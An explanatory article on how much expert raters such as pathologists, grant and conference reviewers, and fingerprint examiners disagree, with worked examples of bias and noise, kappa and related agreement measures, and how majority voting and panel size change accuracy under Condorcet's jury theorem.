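# Disagreement among expert reviewers, and how majority voting and panel size change their accuracy

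## What do noise, agreement and accuracy mean when experts judge the same items?

Many decisions depend on expert judgment, such as whether a biopsy shows cancer or whether a research proposal deserves money. Experts often reach different answers from the same evidence, so institutions commonly ask several experts and take the majority answer. Research on this practice measures how much experts disagree, how often they are right, and how much a vote improves on one person's answer.

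In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) had 187 American pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, examine slides from 240 skin biopsies. Between 36 and 39 pathologists looked at each slide. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different diagnostic terms. That count overstates the practical disagreement, because many of the terms lead to the same treatment. The researchers therefore sorted the terms into five classes, from class I (mostly ordinary moles) to class V (thicker invasive melanomas).

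Each slide in the study is an *item*, or one thing to judge, and each pathologist is a *rater*. A *panel* is a group of raters whose judgments of an item are combined. A *reference standard* is the answer used to score judgments, such as a later outcome, a laboratory test or an official decision. No biological test settles the diagnosis of these skin lesions, so Elmore and colleagues mainly used the consensus of three experienced specialists. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which a judgment matches the reference standard. It was 52% across all 8,976 judgments in the study.

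*Chance level* is the accuracy that guessing would produce: 20% with five equally likely classes, 50% with two. Beating it is a weak test when one answer is much more common than the rest, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the mix of items behind it. The researchers deliberately filled their set with difficult slides, but in ordinary practice about 83% of such biopsies belong to class I. A rater who always wrote "class I" would therefore match the reference standard 83% of the time in ordinary practice and miss every melanoma. Elmore and colleagues estimate that pathologists would match it 82.8% of the time on that mix.

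### Bias and noise

*Bias* is an error that judgments share in one direction, and *noise* is unwanted variation between judgments of the same item. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, compares the two to shots at a target. A rifle with a bent sight puts its shots close together but off centre, while poor marksmen scatter theirs around the bull's-eye. Someone who sees only the back of the target can measure the scatter but can't tell how far off centre the shots are. Similarly, researchers can measure noise without a reference standard but need one to measure bias.

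For numerical judgments the two combine exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a tumour is 20 mm across and four radiologists measure it as 21, 21, 25 and 25 mm. Their errors are 1, 1, 5 and 5 mm. The bias is the average error, 3 mm. The noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which is 2 mm because each measurement lies 2 mm from the group's average of 23 mm. The average squared error is (1 + 1 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 13, which equals 3² + 2². For any set of measurements, the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. This is because each error is the bias plus a deviation from it, and the deviations sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel in the average.

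Replacing the four measurements with their average, 23, cuts the squared error from 13 to 9. Averaging removes the noise but leaves all of the bias, which is why combining raters improves accuracy only up to a point. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist among the book's three authors, told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the identity is "completely trivial" and yet extremely important. He suspected that noise is often the larger source of error, though the identity doesn't show which is larger. He also stressed that only "unwanted" variation counts as noise, since nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical.

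The book divides noise further. *Level noise* comes from some raters being harsher than others across the board. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, for instance, nine breast pathologists graded the same slides, and some leaned towards lower grades while others leaned higher. *Pattern noise* comes from raters responding differently to particular items, so that they would rank the items differently even if they were equally harsh overall. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's formula, in which system noise is the total:

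system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

A table of two reviewers scoring two proposals out of ten is enough to see it work.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Reviewer B | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Level noise is the standard deviation of the reviewers' averages, a definition also used in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024). Here the averages are 7 and 5, so level noise is 1. The variance between reviewers is 4 on proposal 1 and 0 on proposal 2, so system noise², the average of the two, is 2. Subtracting level noise² leaves 1 for pattern noise². This remaining disagreement is visible after correcting for harshness by taking a point off each of A's scores and adding a point to each of B's. A's scores become 7 and 5 and B's become 5 and 7, so the reviewers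 are equally generous but still disagree about which proposal is better.

*Occasion noise* is variation within one rater over time, caused by tiredness, mood or anything else that changes between sittings. Wahid and colleagues treat it as a part of pattern noise. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise* calls the other part stable pattern noise, the lasting differences in how people weigh the features of a case. To separate the two, researchers have to show raters the same item twice. Elmore and colleagues showed pathologists the same slides at least eight months apart, without telling them that the slides were the same. Pathologists chose the same class both times in 67% of cases, while two different pathologists chose the same class 55% of the time. Without occasion noise the first figure would have been 100%, so much of the apparent disagreement between people would probably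 also appear if one person judged twice.

A study in which experts judge only one case cannot separate level noise from pattern noise. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) used a Polish judicial exam in which 232 candidates sentenced the same defendant from the same court file of more than 100 pages. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The candidates' careers depended on the exam, so inattention is unlikely to explain the spread. But with only one defendant, we can't tell whether a candidate who chose prison is harsh in general or only about this case.

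### Measures of agreement

Most expert judgments are categories, and for those the simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters who guess will also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and its denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that any pair of raters could achieve. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate and negative for agreement below it.

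Take 100 items that two raters answer with yes or no.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A says yes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| A says no | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 items, or 70%. Each says yes 55% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes on 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of items and no on 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, so chance agreement is 50.5%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical review of kappa and its alternatives, has a shortcut for two-by-two tables that gives the same answer.

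The definition of chance agreement is a modelling choice. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several, including one in which each rater tosses a fair coin. That would put chance agreement at 50% and kappa at 0.40. The choice of definition hardly matters in this table, but it matters a great deal when one answer dominates. Suppose both raters say yes to 70 items, never both say no, and split on the remaining 30 as before. Agreement is still 70%. Each rater says yes 85% of the time, so chance agreement by Cohen's definition rises to 74.5% and kappa falls to about −0.18. With the fair coin, kappa would still be 0.40. Comparing kappas from studies with different mixes of items is therefore risky, and it helps to have the raw agreement alongside.

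*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to larger panels. It uses the share of rater pairs who agree on each item, averaged over all items, and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole panel uses each category. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists sorted 792 suspicious lesions into four categories, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70. Pairwise agreement can be low even when the panel has a clear majority. If eight raters split five to three on an item, only 13 of their 28 pairs agree.

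In their basic form, both kappas treat every disagreement alike, which loses information when the categories have an order. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses four tiers for research ideas: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A disagreement between "exceptional" and "strong" is much smaller than one between "exceptional" and "limited". *Krippendorff's alpha* equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with each disagreement weighted by the distance between the two ratings. In the version for ordered categories, this distance depends on how many of the ratings given lie between the two answers. If all four tiers are equally common, a disagreement between "exceptional" and "limited" counts nine times as much as one between adjacent tiers.

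Different measures of agreement can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ratings. Two raters could judge 100 ideas and always differ by one tier, with one saying "exceptional" where the other says "strong", or "fair" where the other says "limited", equally often each way round. Kappa would be −0.33, which is worse than chance, but alpha would be about 0.60 because the raters reliably separate the top half from the bottom half. Both numbers are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the exact tier affects the decision.

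For numerical scores the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. If the items' variance is 6, level noise² is 1 and pattern noise² is 1, the intraclass correlation is 6/8, or 0.75. Some versions leave out level noise, because uniform harshness doesn't change a ranking, and would give 6/7, or 0.86. Like kappa, the measure depends on which items are scored. If the same raters, with the same noise, scored a shortlist whose variance was only 1, it would drop from 0.75 to 0.33. Low agreement among reviewers of a shortlist may therefore be due more to the similarity of the finalists than to the reviewers.

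### Agreement is not accuracy

None of these measures involves a reference standard, so raters can score perfectly on all of them and still be wrong. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, three FBI fingerprint examiners matched a print on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A fourth, court-appointed examiner agreed. The print belonged to an Algerian national (Los Angeles Times, 2006). The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, concluded that an extraordinarily rare resemblance had confused all four examiners, with as many as 10 points on the print corresponding to details in Mayfield's. Because all four gave the same wrong answer, their error was entirely bias, in the terms above, with no noise.

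Raters can also disagree often even when their majority is always right. Suppose five raters answer 100 yes-or-no questions, split three to two on every one, and the three are always right. Only 4 of the 10 pairs of raters agree on each question, and the average rater is right 60% of the time. If the reference standard were reversed, so that the two were always right, the majority would be wrong every time, but the agreement figures would stay the same because nobody's answers would have changed.

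Raters can be equally noisy on two questions but less accurate on one of them. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0, the mean squared error equals bias² plus noise². When 40% of raters are wrong on a question, bias² is 0.16 and noise² is 0.24, for a mean squared error of 0.40. When 60% are wrong, bias² rises to 0.36 and noise² is still 0.24, for a mean squared error of 0.60.

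The rate of agreement between two raters limits how high or low their average accuracy can be. When they split on a yes-or-no item, exactly one of them is right. The pair in the worked table split on 30 items out of 100, so their average accuracy must be between 15% and 85%. It would be 85% if both were right on the other 70 items, and 15% if both were wrong on them. Heavy disagreement therefore proves that some raters are making errors, but close agreement does not show whether they are accurate.

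### Majority votes and ties

A *majority vote* takes the raters' most common answer. With two options, the winner has more than half the votes unless there is a tie. With three or more, the winner may have fewer than half, which is strictly called a *plurality*. The distinction matters most for ordered categories. If four pathologists call a lesion benign, three call it early melanoma and three call it invasive melanoma, "benign" wins the plurality although six of the ten think the lesion is melanoma. The median answer is early melanoma.

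An odd number of raters prevents ties when there are two options, but not when there are more. Some researchers break ties at random. With two raters and yes-or-no items, the vote is then right whenever both raters are right and half the time when they disagree, so it is exactly as accurate as the two raters are on average. Other researchers drop tied items from the analysis. This tends to make the panel look more accurate than it is, because the items that split a panel are usually the hard ones.

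When votes don't settle a case, medical researchers often use a rule they can justify. For one of their alternative reference standards, Elmore and colleagues took the most frequent class among all the pathologists who had seen a slide, and resolved the three ties by choosing the more severe diagnosis. This is sensible where missing a melanoma is worse than an unnecessary excision, but it resolves every tie in the same direction, which can add bias. Haggenmüller and colleagues required at least five votes out of eight. For the 72 lesions (9%) that fell short, they relied on the opinion of the panel's most experienced member alone.

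Joann Elmore experienced expert disagreement as a patient before studying it. In *When diagnostic uncertainty hits home* (2017), Elmore describes sending biopsy samples from a suspicious skin lesion to two pathologists. One called it benign and the other suspected invasive melanoma. A third, who had written textbooks on the subject, diagnosed an atypical Spitz lesion, a benign growth that can look like melanoma. Because all three answers differed, a plurality vote could not produce a winner. Taking the most severe answer would have meant treating Elmore for suspected invasive melanoma, while deferring to the most experienced pathologist would have meant a benign diagnosis.

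## How much do experts disagree about the same item?

Much of the evidence on how often experts disagree comes from peer review, because journals, research funders and conferences routinely send the same document to several experts and keep their scores.

### Journal manuscripts

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of reviewers who judged the same submissions, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.21. If two reviewers each recommend accepting half of the manuscripts, they will agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means that they agree on 58.5%.

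Many of the studies reported correlations between reviewers' scores instead. These gave a mean reliability of 0.34, so about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts that the reviewers agreed on. The mean falls to 0.23 when large studies are given more weight, because they found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues attribute this to publication bias, arguing that small studies get published only if they find high agreement. If they are right, the lower average is closer to the true value.

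Bornmann and colleagues tested seven possible reasons why results varied so much between studies. Apart from the number of manuscripts, the only one that mattered was whether the study described the reviewers' rating scale. Studies that left this out reported higher agreement, and the researchers take the omission as a sign of poor quality. Together the two factors explained 87% of the variation between studies. Neither academic discipline nor hiding authors' names from reviewers made a detectable difference. Some of these tests were weak, though, because only 3 of the 44 coefficients in the analysis came from journals known to hide authors' names, and only 4 came from studies that didn't describe the rating scale.

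*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* gives a more favourable view of reviewers at a German journal, who agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection. It attributes the low kappas in this field partly to the choice of statistic. This argument has some merit, because kappa falls when one answer dominates, but it doesn't explain why the correlations between reviewers' scores are also low.

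### Grant applications

The best-known experiment on grants found no agreement among reviewers. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 43 experienced reviewers to score 25 real applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH had funded one batch straight away and the other only after revision, so there was some difference in quality to find (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). Pier and colleagues estimated the intraclass correlation at 0, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 0.14. According to Pier, individual reviewers were "internally very consistent", but they differed from each other in how much they marked an application down for a weakness.

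Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, replied that all 25 applications had won funding, which put them in roughly the top 18%. As with the shortlist in the earlier example, low agreement may then be due to the similarity of the applications. Erosheva and colleagues analysed a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found an intraclass correlation of 0.34 for a single rater. The average of several raters is more reliable than one rater's score, by a standard formula:

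reliability of the average of n raters = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. With r at 0.34 and three raters, the result is 1.02 / 1.68, or 0.61, which Erosheva and colleagues call good agreement. When they kept only the best-scoring applications, the single-rater estimate dropped, and it was exactly zero for any group smaller than the top 69%. They note that, with so few raters per application, the usual estimation method can return zero even when the true value is small but positive.

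The reply probably overstates how much the narrow range matters. Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to pick the best applications and to measure agreement about them, which narrows the spread of average scores even when real differences in quality remain. Pier's reviewers, by contrast, gave fresh scores to applications that other people had selected. In that case, a rough calculation that assumes quality and rating errors follow a bell curve suggests that a single-rater reliability of 0.34 would fall to about 0.21 among the top 18% if three ordinary raters had made the selection, and to about 0.10 if the selection had been perfect. Pier's experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers can hardly rank strong applications, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell strong applications from weak ones.

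A much larger data set from Norway covers applications of every quality. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four funders. On a scale from 1 to 7, reviewers' scores differed from the application's mean score by 0.57 points on average. Most applications scored close to 5, so this was enough to blur the differences between them. The intraclass correlation for a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder.

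One of the four, the Foundation Dam, had both the smallest average deviation (0.54 points) and the lowest intraclass correlation (0.18). Its reviewers gave similar scores to the same application, but also to different applications, so their agreement was little help in choosing between applications. A similar pattern may explain the high agreement that *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports for a European Union research programme, where scores were generally high.

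### Conference papers with two committees

An applicant usually cares more about the decision than the score. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees to see how often their decisions differ. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, from 2021. Each committee had its own reviewers and its own area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. In 2021 the committees did not know that another committee was reviewing the same papers.

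| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |

Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two committees disagreed on only about a quarter of all papers because most of the decisions they agreed on were rejections. In 2021, each committee accepted about 15% of the papers that the other rejected.

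Chance alone would produce substantial agreement. The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If they had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them. They actually disagreed on 23.0%, about a third less, which gives a kappa of 0.34. That kappa is twice the average for journal reviewers, but it measures agreement between whole committees instead of individuals.

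Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement in the 23% figure. Among the remaining papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. Many of the disagreements were mild, however. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go up or down a step, and disagreement falls to 16.0% if these near misses count as agreement.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs and their supervisors what the other committee had written about the disputed papers, and received comments on 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, respondents said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. But borderline papers can't explain all of the disagreement, because on 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite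 decisions.

The choice becomes more arbitrary as it becomes more selective. The conference reserves talks and other special slots for its best papers. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these slots and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only 3.

Reviewers often disagree about a paper's faults as well as its overall merit. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares the written reviews of papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2021 and that two committees had reviewed. Only one reviewer claim in eight exactly matched a point made by the other committee, and one in three matched at some level of detail. Two committees can therefore agree on a decision for largely different reasons.

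### Has conference reviewing become noisier?

The 2014 and 2021 results are similar, even though submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold in between. Huang (2026) reports in *The Review Lottery* that no later experiment of this kind exists. Huang instead used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate the decisions of two committees. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no reliable trend. These figures are probably a little low, because the same method predicted 21.9% disagreement for the 2021 experiment, where the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

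Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, did find a decline in agreement. In their model, the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper falls from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 for the 2027 conference, whose first reviews came out in late 2026. They also simulated accepting the top 32% of papers by average score, then selecting again with new reviewers. The new reviewers would accept 56% of the originally accepted papers in 2023 and 47% for 2027, compared with 32% if papers were chosen at random.

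Huang used final scores, which reviewers may have changed after reading the authors' reply and each other's comments, while Arbuzov and colleagues mainly used scores from before that discussion. Like Huang, they found no trend in final scores up to 2025. A conference's decisions can therefore be about as stable as before even though the first reviews contain less information.

The variance among scores for the same paper fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, from 2.27 to 2.05, so careless reviewing doesn't seem to be the cause of the instability. The variance between papers fell proportionally much more, from 0.73 to 0.49, as fewer papers stood out as clearly good. In 2027 the conference also had fewer reviews per paper and a four-level scale instead of a six-level one. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of that year's extra instability to these changes.

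### Harshness or differences of opinion?

Correcting scores for reviewers' general harshness would have removed only a small part of the disagreement in two studies. Cortes and Lawrence used a model to split the variance in about 6,000 conference review scores from 2014 into 1.28 for quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for general harshness (level noise²) and 1.27 for individual opinions of particular papers (pattern noise²). Harshness therefore made up about a sixth of the disagreement. For the Norwegian funders' scores, Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing every reviewer's harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%.

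Cortes and Lawrence conclude that, after correction for harshness, half of the variation in scores is subjective. The true share is probably larger. If individual reviewers' scores correlated at 0.50, the formula above implies that the averages of three reviewers would correlate at 0.75 between committees. The actual correlation was 0.55, which corresponds to about 0.29 for individuals. A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, so their scores agree more than those of reviewers on different committees. In 2021 the committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion. For averages of four reviewers, the usual number by Huang's count, this corresponds to about 0.25 for individuals.

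These estimates are close to those for journals and grants. In most of the large data sets, a single reviewer's reliability is between 0.2 and 0.35.

### Research ideas

Reviewers seem to agree even less when they judge an idea that nobody has carried out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 79 researchers in natural language processing to review proposals written by other researchers or by a language model. To measure agreement, they randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and checked how often the other half put these ideas on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, averaged over repeated splits, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

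For comparison, they give 66% for reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for ICLR in 2024. The NeurIPS figure comes from the experiment with two committees. It is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the rate at which one committee confirmed the other's acceptances and the rate at which it confirmed the other's rejections. Based on the counts in the table above, these rates are 49% and 85%, which average to 67%.

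The comparison with NeurIPS is loose. Each idea had only a few reviewers, so each half was one or two people, whereas whole committees made the NeurIPS decisions after discussion. Smaller groups agree less even if their members are just as reliable. The reviewers also had no experimental results to judge. Still, the halves barely beat chance at separating the best-rated ideas from the worst-rated ones, which should be easier than judging borderline papers.

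### The same expert twice

None of these peer-review studies asked a reviewer to judge the same document again after a long gap. Apparently lasting differences of opinion between two reviewers may therefore be partly occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgment of the same item from one time to another. Fingerprint examiners are easier to retest because they see many similar pairs of prints and are less likely to recognize a repeated one.

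In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months. Each examiner repeated 25 comparisons from a pool of 744 pairs of prints. A pair consisted of a latent print, left on an object by accident, and a print taken deliberately from a known person. Examiners could decide that the prints had the same source (an *individualization*) or different sources (an *exclusion*), or that the comparison was inconclusive.

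When fingerprint examiners judged the same evidence a second time, they repeated 89.1% of their individualizations and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive, so examiners seldom switched from one definite answer to the opposite one. Their repeat rates are well above the 67% for the pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study, but the pathologists had more categories and harder cases, so the gap doesn't show that fingerprint examiners are more careful.

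### Experience, training and rubrics

More experienced reviewers do not necessarily write better reviews. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers at a medical specialty journal, whose editors had graded 2,856 of their reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or in appraising research predicted the grades. According to the editorial *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007), the only reviewers who did significantly better were those less than ten years out of training and those who worked in teaching hospitals. These results are only indirect evidence of how much reviewers disagree, because a good review need not agree with other reviews.

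Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among hand-picked specialists than among general panel members, the opposite of what they expected. Specialists may notice more things to disagree about, or funders may send them the most complex applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also reports no more agreement among reviewers with more expertise. Pairs with more expertise and pairs with less both agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of that gap arises because a second reviewer is unlikely to pick the same applications when few score high enough to fund. The NeurIPS committees likewise confirmed far more rejections than acceptances.

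Training reviewers has not been shown to help much either. The *PLoS Medicine* editorial mentions a randomised trial in which training had only a small, short-lived effect on reviewers' performance. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, point out that earlier programmes had been general and brief, so more intensive training might still work. But Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent Cochrane review (a systematic survey of the medical literature) that covered ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers and found no clear evidence that any method works.

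There is less direct evidence about rubrics, which set out the criteria and what each score means. Si and colleagues' review form explained its scores in detail, but agreement was only 56.1%. Three of the Norwegian funders have used the same three criteria since 2019, and their reviewers still disagree a lot. Neither example shows how much reviewers would have disagreed without a rubric. Disagreement in the Norwegian data fell by about 12% over ten years, and it was about 6% lower among reviewers with a more in-depth role. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and example answers but expect only incremental gains. More than half of the variation in disagreement was specific to a particular reviewer's reading of a particular application.

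### Legitimate disagreement

Some researchers think that reviewers ought to disagree. Bornmann and colleagues quote Bailar, who sees too much agreement as a sign that the reviewers are too similar and that some are redundant. They also quote Langfeldt, who argues that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents a wide range of views about what makes research valuable. An editor who sends a manuscript to a generalist and a specialist will probably get less agreement than from two specialists, but may learn more.

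Authors' opinions of their own work support the idea that merit is partly subjective. In a survey of people who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time. They knew the papers far better than any reviewer could, so haste and ignorance are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence add that, if errors are inevitable, inconsistent errors may be better than consistent ones. For example, two committees that chose papers by the length of the reference list would agree perfectly, but they would reject the same kind of paper every time.

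Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful but argue that there is a limit. They compare a reviewer to a thermometer, which is still useful if two readings taken moments apart differ by 0.3 °C but unreliable if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason for the variation. If new reviewers would probably reverse a decision, it depends too much on who reviewed it, even if each reviewer had sound reasons.

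Legitimate differences in criteria also can't justify occasion noise, since an examiner who changes an answer after seven months usually hasn't changed criteria. And if several perspectives are valuable, every application should get the same mix of them. Suppose a funder values both theory and experiment but assigns reviewers at random. One application may get three theorists and another may get three experimentalists, so each is judged on only half of what the funder cares about. Assigning at least one reviewer of each kind to every application would preserve the disagreement and make the outcome depend less on luck.

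## Why does a majority vote help, and why do the gains level off?

Disagreement among raters also makes a vote useful. If a panel's members always gave the same answer, one member would be as accurate as the whole panel. When they disagree, some of them are wrong, and a vote corrects their errors whenever the right answer gets the most votes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how much majority voting can improve accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version of his theorem for a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every rater has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that raters are independent, so knowing whether one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises with each step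 from one odd panel size to the next and approaches 100%.

Take three raters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For any odd panel of n raters, the same reasoning gives:

accuracy of the vote = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k above n/2

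Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n.

| Panel size | Vote accuracy if each rater is right 60% of the time | Vote accuracy if each rater is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 21 | 82.6% | 17.4% |

Voting makes the less accurate raters worse, and by exactly as much as it helps the others. To see why, suppose two more raters join an odd panel. They can change the result only if the panel was split by a single vote and both of them side with the minority. If the right answer was one vote ahead, two wrong newcomers spoil a correct decision. If it was one vote behind, two right newcomers rescue a wrong one. With m = (n + 1)/2, the net effect is:

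gain from two more raters = (2p − 1) × C(n, m) × (p(1 − p))^m

Every factor here is positive except possibly 2p − 1, so a larger panel votes more accurately if p is above one half and less accurately if p is below it. The gains shrink as the panel grows but never reach zero. When p is 0.6, going from one rater to three adds 4.8 percentage points, but going from nine to eleven adds only 2.0. As the panel grows further, the share of raters who are right approaches 60%, by the law of large numbers, and the chance that it falls below half approaches zero.

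The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this convergence as fast even for slightly competent raters, but the speed depends on how far their accuracy is above 50%. With 101 raters who are each 60% accurate, the majority vote is right about 98% of the time, whereas at 51% accuracy it takes about 6,800 raters for the vote to be right 95% of the time.

Raters don't need to be equally good for a majority vote to help. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld) reviewed how a group's accuracy depends on its members' accuracy, its voting rule and its size. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) then proved a version of the theorem for unequal raters, which requires their average accuracy to exceed one half. If three independent raters are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, their average accuracy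 is 60% and their majority is right 66.6% of the time. That is slightly better than three independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, but far worse than the best rater alone.

### More than two options

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality votes among any number of options. Their version requires each rater to be more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. With four options, a rater can therefore be useful with an accuracy well below 50%, provided that the errors are spread across the wrong options.

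Suppose raters choose the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. With ties broken at random, a panel of three is right 44.8% of the time, a panel of five 50.9% and a panel of 21 about 76%. As with two options, very large panels approach 100% accuracy.

Now suppose that raters choosing among four options are still right 40% of the time but pick one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Their accuracy is far above the chance level of 25%, but the popular wrong answer will win the vote more often as the panel grows. With two options, a rater who beats chance must favour the right answer, but with four, raters can each beat chance and still gain nothing from a large vote.

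### Items of unequal difficulty

Condorcet's calculation assumes that all items are equally hard, but real items vary in difficulty. Suppose instead that 60% of items are easy and 40% are hard, and that 80% of raters are right on each easy item but only 30% are right on each hard one. The average rater is still right 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of the time, and raters still answer independently of one another on any given item. However, adding raters now has a very different effect on the accuracy of the majority vote.

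| Panel size | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 63.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 62.4% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 61.0% |
| Very large | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Condorcet's formula would give a panel of 21 an accuracy of 82.6%, but in this example it is 61.0%, barely better than a single rater. Voting raises accuracy on the easy items and lowers it on the hard ones. The gains are larger at first but level off sooner, because the raters' 80% accuracy on easy items is further from an even split than their 30% accuracy on hard ones. A panel of seven is right on nearly all the easy items, and adding more raters mainly makes it wrong more often on the hard ones.

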